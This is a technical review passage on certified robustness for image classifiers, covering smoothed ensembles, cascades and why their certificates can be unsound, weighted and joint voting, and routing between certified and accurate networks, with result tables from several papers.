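The main experiments used ten 110-layer networks (ResNet110) for CIFAR-10 and three 50-layer networks (ResNet50) for ImageNet. Horváth and colleagues tried several training methods. Gaussian training adds noise to the training images. Consistency training also penalizes a network for giving different outputs on different noisy copies of an image. SmoothAdv applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. The table compares each ensemble with its strongest member, using σ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and σ = 1.0 for ImageNet.

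| Dataset and training | Networks | ACR | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
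| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 1 | 1.022 | 43.2% | 39.8% | 35.0% | 29.4% |
| ImageNet, consistency | 3 | 1.108 | 44.6% | 40.2% | 37.2% | 34.0% |

With Gaussian training, the ensemble raised both clean and certified accuracy rather than trading one for the other. The gains were smaller with better training methods, likely because consistency training already makes a network's output vary less under noise, leaving less variance for averaging to remove.

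Each figure comes from 500 test images, so one image changes it by 0.2 percentage points. The rise in clean accuracy from 63.2% to 65.0% is a net gain of nine images. But random variation in training does not explain the gains. Horváth and colleagues also grouped 50 ResNet20 networks into ten ensembles of five. At σ = 0.25 with Gaussian training, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 averaged 43.7% for single networks and 51.0% for ensembles, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

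These results were the best published in 2021, but single systems have since improved. At σ = 0.25, the ensemble of ten Gaussian-trained networks reached 83.4% clean accuracy, compared with 86.6% for the diffusion-based system in the study by Sun, Mao and Vechev.

An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computation to certify as one member. For a fairer comparison, Horváth and colleagues gave a single network ten times as many noisy copies of each input. The ensemble stayed well ahead with Gaussian training, with an ACR of 0.648 against 0.552, but its lead almost disappeared with consistency training, at 0.756 against 0.752.

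The ensemble is better at moderate radii and the single network at very large ones, a difference that is not visible in the ACR. The million copies hardly changed the single network's certified accuracy at any radius up to 1.75. At radius 1.0 it rose from 36.0% to 36.4%, while the ensemble certified 38.6%. Most of the increase in ACR came from images on which the network was already very consistent, since more copies allow larger radii there. At radius 2.0 the single network certified 14.6% of images and the ensemble none, because its 100,000 copies cannot certify a radius above about 1.9 at this noise level.

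This comparison equalizes the compute used for certification but doesn't account for training. The ensemble's ten consistency-trained networks took about 33 hours to train on one graphics card, and a single SmoothAdv network took 27.5 hours. With roughly the same training time, the ensemble had much higher clean accuracy (65.0% against 52.6%). Their certified accuracy was about the same at radius 1.25, and the SmoothAdv network's was higher at larger radii (28.0% against 26.2% at radius 1.5).

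Members of uneven quality can weaken an ensemble. The three SmoothAdv networks for ImageNet were trained with different attack strengths, and their clean accuracies ranged from 32.0% to 40.6%. Their ensemble's clean accuracy was 38.6%, lower than the best member's, although its ACR was higher than any member's.

### Reducing the cost of certification

Certifying 500 CIFAR-10 images took Horváth and colleagues 4.1 hours with one ResNet110 and 41.2 hours with an ensemble of ten. They proposed two ways to reduce this time.

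Adaptive sampling applies when the user needs to know only whether an image is robust at one radius r, chosen in advance. After picking a candidate class, the procedure works in up to s stages:

1. Draw a fresh set of noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate class.
2. Compute a lower bound on p with confidence 1 − α/s. If it is high enough to certify radius r, return the class.
3. Otherwise, compute an upper bound on p. If even this is too low for radius r, abstain.
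4. If neither bound settles the matter, go on to the next stage with a larger set. After the last stage, abstain.

Each stage is another chance to certify an image by mistake. Dividing α by s keeps the total probability of such a mistake at or below α. Abstaining too early loses a certificate but does not make the certifier unsound.

The experiments used stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies. The last stage is larger than the usual 100,000 to make up for the stricter confidence level. For an ensemble of ten consistency-trained networks at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the first 100 copies were enough for 84.8% of images. The average number of copies per image fell by a factor of 55, and certified accuracy stayed at 70.4%. Larger radii require p to be closer to 1, which takes more copies to establish. At r = 0.75, the average fell by a factor of only 5.7.

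The other method, K-consensus, avoids evaluating every member on every noisy copy. It ranks the members by their accuracy on noisy held-out images and evaluates the best K first. If all K predict the same class, the ensemble returns that class without running the rest. This rule assigns one class to each noisy copy, so the ensemble using it is a valid base classifier. The certificate applies only if the deployed system uses the same rule, because the full ensemble may predict a different class.

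For an ensemble of ten ResNet110 networks, K = 5 made certification 1.6 times faster and left the ACR unchanged at 0.583. K = 2 made it 3.3 times faster but lowered the ACR to 0.576, still well above the best single network's 0.546.

Combining adaptive sampling with K = 5 made certification 67 times faster at r = 0.25, reducing the ensemble's time from 41.2 hours to about 37 minutes. A single network takes 4.1 hours under the standard procedure and about seven minutes with adaptive sampling, so the ensemble still takes about five times as long as a single network certified in the same way.

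### Learned weights

Liu and colleagues combined ensembles with randomized smoothing before Horváth and colleagues did. Their method, SWEEN (smoothed weighted ensembling), gives each member its own weight. To find the weights, they freeze the networks and minimize the weighted ensemble's ordinary classification loss on noisy images. They also prove that, with enough networks, training images and noise samples, the learned ensemble's loss comes close to that of the best possible weighted mixture of such networks.

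On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ensemble of six networks with 20 to 110 layers, all trained with Gaussian noise, reached 71.7% clean accuracy and 31.0% certified accuracy at radius 1.0, while the best figures for any single member were 69.6% and 24.7%. Three small networks together certified 27.7%, against 25.0% for a single ResNet110, and took 36% less time to train. With MACER, a training method that directly enlarges certified radii, the three small networks only matched the ResNet110, with an ACR of 0.727 against 0.726.

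Learned weights probably contribute little when the members are similar. Horváth and colleagues compared learned and equal weights for ten ResNet110 networks at σ = 0.25, and equal weights did slightly better, with an ACR of 0.541 against 0.538. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, eight ResNet110 networks that differed only in random seed still gave a large gain, from 0.581 for the best member to 0.691 for the ensemble. Most of SWEEN's benefit therefore seems to come from averaging. Learned weights may matter more when some members are much weaker than others. Liu and colleagues fitted the weights on images from what they call the evaluation set. If these were also the test images, the accuracies are slightly too high, although a handful of weights leaves little room for overfitting.

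Horváth and colleagues object that SWEEN does not give strong certificates for individual inputs, because Liu and colleagues do not account for sampling confidence or correct for multiple tests. The objection is fair to SWEEN's theorems, which concern average performance over the data, but it seems too strong for the reported certificates. Liu and colleagues state that they certified all results with the algorithms of Cohen and colleagues, using 100,000 copies and α = 0.001. If they treated the weighted ensemble as one base classifier, they ran one test per image and each certificate has the usual 99.9% confidence. They would have needed to correct for multiple tests if they had bounded each member's vote share separately and combined the bounds, since any of those bounds could fail.

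SWEEN also has an early-exit rule, which evaluates the members in order of weight and stops once the leading class seems certain. At σ = 0.25, the rule reduced network evaluations per image from 600,600 to 246,981 and the ACR from 0.560 to 0.547. The rule relies on an approximate confidence interval, but the certificate remains valid as long as certification and deployment both use the rule.

### Training members to differ

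The variance formula suggests that lowering the correlation between members should help more than adding members. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) train for lower correlation in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond*. Their method, diversity-regularized training, fine-tunes several pretrained networks to have diverse gradients and large margins.

A short calculation shows why these two properties matter. Let m be the ensemble's margin over another class at x, and let g be the gradient of that margin, which is the weighted sum of the members' gradients. Suppose that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then no perturbation up to length r can reverse the margin if

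‖g‖ ≤ m/r − Lr/2.

Conversely, if no such perturbation exists, then ‖g‖ is at most m/r + Lr/2. Both conditions are easier to meet when margins are large or when the members' gradients point in different directions, which makes their sum shorter. RobBoost benefits from the same cancellation when the members' slopes have opposite signs. Smoothing guarantees a finite L because averaging over Gaussian noise removes abrupt changes in the output.

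Yang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an ensemble can always achieve higher certified robustness than a single base model. They also report that their training method gave the best certified ℓ2 robustness at the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The method requires a lot of computation because it adds a fine-tuning stage to the training of several networks. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2022) make this criticism in *ON MULTI-HEAD ENSEMBLE OF SMOOTHED CLASSIFIERS FOR CERTIFIED ROBUSTNESS* and propose SPACTE, a design that needs less computation. It uses one network whose early layers, the backbone, feed several output heads. Each head produces its own logits, and the base classifier averages them. The backbone runs only once for each noisy copy. Certifying an image took 17.3 seconds with one ordinary network, 91.3 seconds with five networks and 30.3 seconds with five heads.

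Heads on a shared backbone could easily become nearly identical, so SPACTE adds a penalty that pushes their weight vectors towards being orthogonal. Each head also estimates how difficult each training image is under noise, which determines how much that image counts in training the next head. The last head does the same for the first. Training moves gradually from easy images to hard ones.

Fang and colleagues report that SPACTE achieves stronger certified robustness than an ensemble of separate networks. The variance argument gives some reason for caution, because any error that noise causes in the shared backbone reaches every head. Orthogonal weights do not guarantee that the heads make errors on different noisy copies of the input.

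Horváth and colleagues also reused one ordinary classifier with four different denoisers, which remove noise from an image before classification, and averaged the results. At σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 36.8% for the strongest denoiser to 45.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.2%.

Another way to form a vote is to randomly change the weights of a single trained network. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, study a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to both the weights and the input and returns the most frequent class. Their main theorem is that, with high probability over the choice of training set, the classifier's expected error on new data under perturbations within a certain radius is at most its margin-based training error plus a penalty term. This guarantee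 applies to the data distribution as a whole, whereas CERTIFY gives one for each image.

The radius and the penalty term both depend on the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector). Jin and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that keeps these norms small by discouraging correlated outputs within a layer. They report better certified robustness with little extra training time. All the voters are variations on one network, so the method doesn't require training several, but its results aren't evidence about ensembles of separately trained members.

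### CEAR

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) seeks diversity by training each of five members with a different noise level, drawn at random from between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base value. The members learn from the softened class probabilities of teacher networks rather than from the labels alone. The ensemble then combines the members' probabilities using either a weighted average that favours members with higher certified accuracy or a geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the members' outputs, so a single extreme member cannot move it far.

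To obtain a certificate, Sadig and colleagues use the ensemble as the base classifier in ordinary randomized smoothing. The certified classifier takes a majority vote over the ensemble's predictions on noisy copies of the input, with noise of standard deviation 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 on CIFAR-10.

The inference procedure in the same paper instead passes an input through the members with light noise, of standard deviation 0.03 for CIFAR-10, and combines their outputs once. This noise is meant to make attacks harder by obscuring the gradients. A certificate for the majority vote does not apply to this procedure, which can return a different class than the vote does, both on the original image and on a perturbed one. To obtain the guarantee, a user would have to deploy the smoothed majority vote, with many noisy copies of the input for each prediction.

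CEAR's baselines are also weak. Sadig and colleagues compare it with a single smoothed network and with their own run of SWEEN. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, their single ResNet110 certified 15% of images, SWEEN 20% and the best version of CEAR 25%. Using the same architecture and noise level with plain Gaussian training, Horváth and colleagues certified 22.0% with a single network, and Liu and colleagues certified 25.0%. CEAR therefore only matches a well-trained single network at this radius and falls short of the 27.7% that Liu and colleagues obtained with three smaller networks.

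Some of the reported figures also cannot be right. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the single-network baseline at σ = 0.25 reportedly certifies 7% of images at radius 0.4 and 9% at radius 0.5. Any image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4, so certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius.

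## Cascades and voting built from finished certificates

Averaging requires every member's scores, but some ensembles need only each member's label for the input and whether its certifier could prove that label constant within distance ε. A fixed rule combines these outputs into one label and one certificate. Mangal and colleagues call such systems query-access ensembles. They are easy to assemble because the members can be different kinds of models, such as neural networks and decision trees, and each can keep its own certifier. But a member's certificate covers only that member, while the ensemble may rely on different members at different points of the perturbation ball.

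### Training a cascade

A cascade runs its members in a fixed order and returns the label and certificate of the first one that can certify the input. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, built cascades to make up for a side effect of certified training. Their certifier computes a lower bound on each margin, and this bound contains a penalty that grows with ε and with the size of the network's slopes. Training against the penalty shrinks the weights. Wong and colleagues found that many filters typically ended up at exactly zero, so even a large network used only part of its capacity. They therefore added more networks, each with its own part of the data:

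1. Train a network for certified robustness on all training images.
2. Remove the images that this network certifies.
3. Train the next network on the images that are left, and repeat.

At test time, an input that no member can certify gets no certificate. Both training and testing use the certificate for the predicted label, whether or not that label is correct. If an early member certifies a wrong label, no later member can correct it.

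The table shows some of the reported results, converted from error rates to accuracies. The cascades' certified accuracies are only claims at this point, since they rest on the assumption that a member's certificate is also valid for the cascade.

| Dataset, radius and network | Single, certified | Single, clean | Cascade, claimed certified | Cascade, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1, small | 95.0% | 98.6% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
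| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3, small | 56.9% | 85.1% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58, small | 43.7% | 86.9% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255, residual | 53.9% | 68.3% | 63.6% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, residual | 21.8% | 28.7% | 29.1% | 29.2% |

Claimed certified accuracy rose in every experiment, by as much as 32 points, but clean accuracy usually fell. Wong and colleagues expected this drop because a cascade tends to bring the two figures closer together. For the small networks under ℓ∞ perturbations, clean and certified accuracy were identical. Clean accuracy rose slightly only at 8/255, where the single networks were already very inaccurate.

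### Why a cascade of sound certifiers is unsound

Mangal and colleagues proved that a cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certifier is sound. Their proof is a counterexample with two members. Here is a version on the number line, with ε = 1. Both members predict "cat" below a boundary and "dog" above it. Member A's boundary is 0 and member B's is 1.8. Both certifiers are exact, so each certifies an input whenever its member's boundary is more than 1 away.

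At x = 0.5, A predicts "dog" but cannot certify it, because its boundary is only 0.5 away. B's boundary is 1.3 away, so B certifies "cat", and the cascade returns "cat" with a certificate. Moving the input by 0.7, to x′ = 1.2, puts it 1.2 away from A's boundary, so A certifies "dog" and the cascade returns "dog". B's certificate was true, since B still predicts "cat" at 1.2, but the cascade doesn't use B there.

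Reversing the order does not help. With B first, the cascade again returns a certified "cat" at 0.5. At 1.2, B still predicts "cat", but its boundary is only 0.6 away, so it can no longer certify that label, and the cascade moves on to A, which certifies "dog". This can happen because a certificate at x guarantees that a member's label stays the same throughout the ball, but not that the member can still certify it there.

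A perturbation may also leave the cascade with no certified member. Under the definition Mangal and colleagues use, the cascade returns the last member's label without a certificate, and this label can differ from the one at x. Wong and colleagues' algorithm returns no certificate in that case.

All these failures happen because a perturbation can change which member supplies the label. Some routed systems therefore also certify the choice of model, including systems that choose between noise levels for randomized smoothing.

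A member that predicts the cascade's label at x cannot certify a different label at any x′ within ε, because that certificate would also cover x and contradict the member's prediction there. The cascade's certificate therefore holds at x if all members predict the same label there and the last member certifies it. This rule gives a sound certifier but no benefit, because it certifies only inputs that the last member certifies on its own.

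Running several certifiers on one network resembles a cascade, in which each member's proof concerns a different function. It is safe because all the proofs concern the same function, so one valid proof is enough. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) describes CORE, a procedure that runs certifiers on each rival class, starting with those that need the least computation, until one rules the class out. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) computes several certified radii for the same smoothed classifier and keeps the largest. This adds almost no computation because all the radii use the same noisy samples.

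### Attacks on the trained cascades

To see how much this matters in practice, Mangal and colleagues attacked the cascades that Wong and colleagues had trained and released. Their attack, CasA, follows the logic of the counterexample:

1. Find the cascade's label at x, and list the members that predict a different label there. Always add the last member, because the cascade may fall back on it.
2. For each listed member, search the ball for a point where that member can certify its label and all earlier members fail to certify. For the last member, a changed label is enough, with or without a certificate.
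3. Stop as soon as the cascade's prediction changes.

Running the real certifiers at every step of the search is slow, so the main experiments used a substitute. It raises the target member's score for its own label and pushes the earlier members' scores towards equality, which makes their certificates likely to fail. On one MNIST cascade, the substitute cut the time for a batch of 32 images from 4.34 minutes to 0.06.

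The cascades had between two and seven members. Mangal and colleagues did not test the residual networks for ℓ∞ perturbations on CIFAR-10, including the cascade behind the 63.6% that Wong and colleagues reported at 2/255, because the released versions contained only one member each. The table shows seven of the 15 cascades tested. "Exact" marks networks trained with the exact bound instead of a faster random estimate of it.

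| Cascade | Best single member, certified | Cascade, claimed certified | Cascade, accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1, small, exact | 95.54% | 96.33% | 11.17% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3, small | 56.21% | 65.41% | 7.67% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58, small, exact | 43.52% | 75.58% | 43.46% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58, small | 43.34% | 74.66% | 45.73% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255, large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 58.15% |
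| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255, large | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255, large | 50.26% | 58.72% | 57.17% |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, the attack succeeded on 88.7% of the images that the cascade had classified correctly and certified. The first member alone certifies 95.54% of the test images, so it must have certified nearly all of these too, and no perturbation within the radius can change its label on them. A user would therefore have been far safer with the first member alone. The attack must have moved the images to points where the first member could no longer certify its label, so that a later member supplied the label. Wong and colleagues had trained the later members only on the few hard images left over, and these members seem to be poor classifiers in general. When all six members vote with equal weight, they classify only 61.68% of clean images correctly, against 98.96%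 for the best member.

The results on CIFAR-10 are less dramatic, which the paper's summary does not reflect. Mangal and colleagues write in their introduction that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always lower" than the certified accuracy of its best member, and they kept this statement in the version published at ICLR 2023. Their results show this for 7 of the 15 cascades, all of them among the eight MNIST cascades, and one of the seven falls short by only 0.06 points. For the seven CIFAR-10 cascades, accuracy under attack was between 1.1 and 6.9 points higher than the best member's certified accuracy.

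The attack found false certificates for every CIFAR-10 cascade, on 2.7% to 17.7% of the images that the cascade had correctly classified and certified. A user cannot tell which certificates are false. The other images survived this one attack but might not survive others, so a cascade's accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the share of images where it is both correct and robust. The best member's certified accuracy is a lower bound on that share for the member. For the large networks at 2/255, the best member is correct and robust on at least 52.65% of images and the cascade on at most 58.15%, so we can't tell from these bounds which is better.

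Changing how the attack searches can also lower the measured accuracy. For the MNIST cascade at 0.3, using the real certifiers in the attack reduced accuracy from 7.67% to 4.93%. On a CIFAR-10 cascade, the two versions of the attack gave accuracies within one percentage point of each other.

### A guarantee over the whole distribution

Cascades can still have a weaker kind of guarantee. In *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022) start from a training method whose classifiers are accurate on ordinary inputs but robust on only a small share β of them, such as 10%. They prove that using this method repeatedly can produce a cascade that is robust on almost all inputs.

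The algorithm, β-RoBoost, resembles the procedure of Wong and colleagues. In each round it trains a new member on the inputs where no earlier member is robust. However, for protection against perturbations of size γ, the theorem also requires each member to be robust out to 2γ on its share of the inputs and to misclassify very few unperturbed inputs.

In the finished cascade, a member supplies a label at an input z only if its prediction is constant within distance γ of z, and otherwise abstains. Suppose z is a perturbed version of x, at most γ away. The ball of radius γ around z then contains x, so the member can only abstain or return its own label for x. If the member is robust at x out to 2γ, its prediction is constant on the whole ball around z, so it does not abstain. The doubled radius thus prevents a member certified at x from losing its certificate at a perturbed input within γ of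 x, which was probably the main problem on MNIST.

An earlier member can still return the wrong label at z, but only if it also misclassifies the unperturbed x. The low error rate makes this rare. Let e be the largest share of inputs that any member misclassifies among those left in its round. Each round leaves at most a fraction 1 − β of the remaining inputs without a robust member, so the chance that some perturbation makes the cascade fail after T rounds is at most

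e/β + (1 − β)ᵀ.

With β = 0.1, 30 members and e = 0.5%, the two terms are 5% and about 4.2%. Members that are each robust on a tenth of their inputs can therefore form a cascade that is robust and correct on more than 90% of inputs.

This statement is about inputs drawn at random from the distribution. It does not certify any particular input, because nobody can tell from x alone whether an earlier member misclassifies it. Mangal and colleagues treat both groups' cascades as unsound, but their counterexample shows only that a member's certificate at x does not certify the cascade at x, which does not contradict the theorem of Blum and colleagues.

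Blum and colleagues also prove that some robustness at 2γ is necessary. If any method can learn a classifier that is robust at γ on nearly all inputs, then a simple modification of that classifier is robust at 2γ on a smaller share, just under half in the two-class case. Robustness at γ alone is not enough when β is one half or less. Their example has infinitely many pairs of points, one positive and one negative, where an attacker can move either point of a pair to the same midpoint. Only one point of each pair occurs in the data, and which one cannot be inferred from the other pairs. A classifier that guesses the label of every midpoint makes no mistakes on unperturbed inputs and is robust on half of them on average, but no learning method can reliably do better. When β is above one half, ordinary boosting works without the larger radius.

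The theorem's conditions are far from what trained networks achieve. The theorem assumes that a perfectly robust classifier exists for the data, and that training keeps succeeding on the data earlier members left over. Blum and colleagues suggest training each network at twice the target radius and filtering the data after each round, but leave to future experiments whether networks would meet the conditions. Wong and colleagues' single networks misclassify more than 30% of clean CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, whereas the example above allows 0.5%.

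### Weighted voting

Mangal and colleagues also propose a combination rule that is sound and still needs only labels and certificates. Each member gets a weight, and the weights sum to 1. The ensemble predicts the label with the most votes, counting votes with and without certificates. It certifies this label if

certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for any one rival.

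The uncertified votes on the right include those for the winner, because those members might change their minds.

To see why the rule is sound, suppose it certifies label y at x, and take any x′ within distance ε of x. Every member that certified y at x still votes for y at x′, because its own certificate is sound. A rival label keeps the votes of members that certified it at x and, at worst, gains every uncertified vote. Members that certified a third label cannot switch to the rival. By the inequality, y still has more votes than the rival, so the ensemble predicts y at x′.

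This argument uses only the certificates at x, so it holds whether or not any member can certify its label at x′. The cascade fails because it does depend on this. In the number-line example, a vote with equal weights has half its votes certified for "cat" at x = 0.5 and the other half uncertified. Certification requires more than half, so the vote does not certify the input.

The rule extends to members that report certified radii, because the inequality can be checked separately at each radius. If three equally weighted members predict the same label with radii of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the vote has a radius of 0.5, because a majority needs two certificates. A vote's radius at an input cannot exceed the largest radius among the members that vote for the winner. A vote can therefore beat its best member on certified accuracy only if different members do well on different inputs.

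Mangal and colleagues give an example with three equally weighted members and 100 test images. Each member classifies correctly and certifies exactly 50 of them:

- Member 1 certifies images 1 to 50.
- Member 2 certifies images 26 to 75.
- Member 3 certifies images 1 to 25 and 51 to 75.

Each of the first 75 images has certificates from exactly two members. Two certified votes outweigh the one remaining vote, whatever it is, so the ensemble certifies all 75 and certified accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. No other arrangement could do better, since the members have 150 certificates in total and each certified image needs two.

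The gain depends on how the certificates overlap. If all three members certify the same 50 images, the vote certifies only those 50. If each member certifies a different third of the images, every image has only one certificate, so the vote certifies none, while a cascade would report all of them as certified.

On real models, voting has not produced a gain. Mangal and colleagues tested equal weights and weights learned by maximizing a smooth approximation of certified accuracy on labelled data. They used the released cascade members and also sets of three networks that they trained separately on all the data, changing only the random seed. The table shows certified accuracy for some of these ensembles.

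| Members | Best single member | Vote, equal weights | Vote, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cascade, MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1, small, exact | 95.54% | 0.01% | 95.54% |
| From cascade, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255, large | 52.65% | 18.07% | 52.65% |
| Separately trained, MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3, small | 56.21% | 55.24% | 56.21% |
| Separately trained, CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255, small | 46.43% | 43.48% | 42.35% |
| Separately trained, CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255, small | 46.05% | 37.07% | 42.12% |

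In 23 comparisons across both kinds of members, neither vote certified more images than the best single member. Cascade members certify almost none of the same images, because each trained only on what the earlier ones could not certify. Separately trained members have the opposite problem, since they mostly certify the same images. Equal voting raised the separately trained members' clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 60.86% to 62.79%, but lowered certified accuracy by about three points.

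In all 23 ensembles, the learned weights gave one member more than half the total weight, so that member alone decided both the label and the certificate. Mangal and colleagues say that their procedure ensures a result no worse than the best single member, but two of the CIFAR-10 ensembles did about four points worse because the procedure had put almost all the weight on a member that was not the best on the test images.

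Mangal and colleagues hope that members trained for the right amount of overlap would do better, but they leave the design of such training to future work. The three-member example shows that the rule allows large gains, but not that any training method can produce members whose certificates are arranged this way.

### Certifying members jointly

The voting rule is often too pessimistic because it assumes that one perturbation could turn all uncertified members towards the same rival. Two members may each have a weak point in the ball without any single perturbation that fools both. A certifier that uses only labels and certificates cannot detect this, so Jonas and Evans analyze the members' internals to check whether one perturbation can fool enough of them at once.

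Unanimous and majority voting can both allow an ensemble to reject an input. Under unanimity, the ensemble returns a label only if all members agree on it. Under majority voting, more than half must agree. The ensemble counts as robust at an input if no perturbation within ε makes it return a wrong label, even if some perturbations make it reject. This guarantee is weaker than an ordinary certificate because an attacker may still be able to force a rejection.

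Under a unanimity rule, one member that provably keeps the correct label throughout the ball is enough, because the members then cannot all agree on a wrong label. A cascade makes the same inference from one certificate without justification, but it is valid here because the ensemble can reject when its members disagree. Proving a majority vote correct from separate certificates requires more than half the members to be certified on the correct label.

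Joint certification can cover inputs where no member has its own certificate. Jonas and Evans obtain it by certifying the average of the members' scores. Suppose a certifier proves that the correct class has the highest average score throughout the ball. If some perturbation in the ball made all members return the same wrong class, each member would score that class above the correct one, and so would the average, which contradicts the proof. A certificate for the average therefore also certifies the unanimous ensemble, even though the deployed system never computes the average.

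They tested this with their digit specialists on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The unanimity column in the table appears to come from certifying one member at a time. The joint column comes from the average and is also valid for unanimity.

| Specialists | Certified, unanimity | Certified, joint | Wrong labels, unanimity | Rejected, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (even and odd digits) | 74.7% | 75.9% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
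| 2 (similar digits together) | 77.3% | 78.1% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 (two digits each) | 84.1% | 85.3% | 0.3% | 8.1% |
| 10 (one digit each) | 85.4% | 85.6% | 0.1% | 9.7% |

Joint certification adds only 0.2 to 1.2 points here, because one specialist usually certifies the image alone. Majority voting with five specialists certified almost no images when it used separate certificates. One typical member certified only 16.7% of the test set, so three members rarely certified the same image. The cascade members failed under equal voting for the same reason.

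The ten-member ensemble returns a wrong label for only 0.1% of clean images, against 5.0% for a single network trained on all digits. But it rejects 9.7% of them. If rejections count as errors, its clean accuracy is 90.2%, lower than the single network's 95.0%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful a rejection is to the user compared with a wrong label.

The single network, which certified 72.7% of the test images, is also a weak baseline. Two years earlier, Wong and colleagues had certified 95.0% with one small network on the same dataset and at the same radius, using a certifier from the same family. Their network misclassified 1.4% of clean images, compared with an average of 1.5% for the ten specialists.

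Jonas and Evans also tried an exact method that searches for the smallest successful perturbation by solving a mixed-integer program. On 100 test images, the average of two shallow networks certified more images than either network alone at every ℓ1 distance tested (the sum of the changes to all pixel values). Both networks were fragile, with robust accuracies of 23% and 28% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02. The method was too slow for the convolutional networks in the main experiment.

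Looking inside the members gives a tighter certificate in a related problem, where an attacker changes training labels instead of the input. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) considers ensembles whose members train on separate parts of the data and then vote. A certificate based only on vote counts has to assume the worst about how easily changed labels can turn each member's vote. The paper instead computes how many labels the attacker must change to move each member to each class, then finds the smallest total that changes the ensemble's prediction. The same calculation does not carry over to input perturbations, because a single perturbation reaches every member at full strength, whereas label changes must be divided among them.

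## Routing between a certified network and an accurate one

A cascade's certificate can fail because a perturbation may change which member supplies the label. A routed system leaves that choice to a separate component, the router, and a certifier can check whether the router's choice stays the same throughout the perturbation ball. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, proposed such a system, called ACE, for deterministic certificates. It has three parts:

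- The **certification network** is usually small, and its training makes many of its predictions certifiable.
- The **core network** is an accurate model, often much larger, whose predictions carry no certificate.
- The **router** picks one of the two networks for each input.

If s(x) is the router's output, 1 for the certification network and 0 for the core network, the system's prediction is

F(x) = s(x) · F_cert(x) + (1 − s(x)) · F_core(x).

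One of the two terms is always zero, so the formula returns one network's label unchanged. Any certified network can be paired with any core network, and the core network needs no retraining. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, one ACE system combined 90.1% clean accuracy with 27.5% certified accuracy.

### When the combined prediction has a certificate

Suppose a certifier proves that, at every point in the ball of radius ε around x, the router outputs 1 and the certification network returns the label y. Then the system's prediction is F(x′) = F_cert(x′) = y for every x′ in the ball. If the router's choice is certified up to radius R_s and the certification network's label up to R_c, the system's certified radius is the smaller of the two. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses the same minimum when certifying both parts by randomized smoothing.

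A one-dimensional example shows why the router needs its own certificate. The certification network predicts "cat" below 3 and "dog" above. The core network predicts "cat" below 1.4 and "dog" above. The router sends inputs below 1.6 to the certification network and all others to the core network. At x = 1, the certification network predicts "cat" and correctly certifies that label for ε = 1, since its decision boundary is 2 away. But if the input moves to 1.8, still within ε, the router sends it to the core network and the system's prediction changes to "dog", even though the certification network would still predict "cat".

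The router's boundary is 0.6 from x, so the system's certified radius at x is 0.6, the smaller of 0.6 and 2. The certificate would hold at ε = 0.5.

A certifier can reach three conclusions about the router, and each requires a different proof about the two networks:

| Router's choice over the ball | Proof needed for a certificate | Usual result in ACE |
|---|---|---|
| Always the certification network | The certification network's label is constant | Certificate, if the proof succeeds |
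| Always the core network | The core network's label is constant | Label without a certificate |
| Not settled | Both labels are constant, and they are the same | Label without a certificate |

The last row is valid because both networks return y everywhere in the ball, so the router's choice doesn't affect the prediction. In the example, if the core network predicted "cat" up to 2.5, the system would predict "cat" over the whole ball at ε = 1, even though the router switches at 1.6.

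In practice, only the first row produces certificates, because the other two require certifying the core network. eth-sri's *ACE*, the ETH Zurich group's code for the paper, tries to certify the core network by default, but its instructions recommend turning this off. The core networks are large and are trained without certified training, so certifying them is usually neither feasible nor successful.

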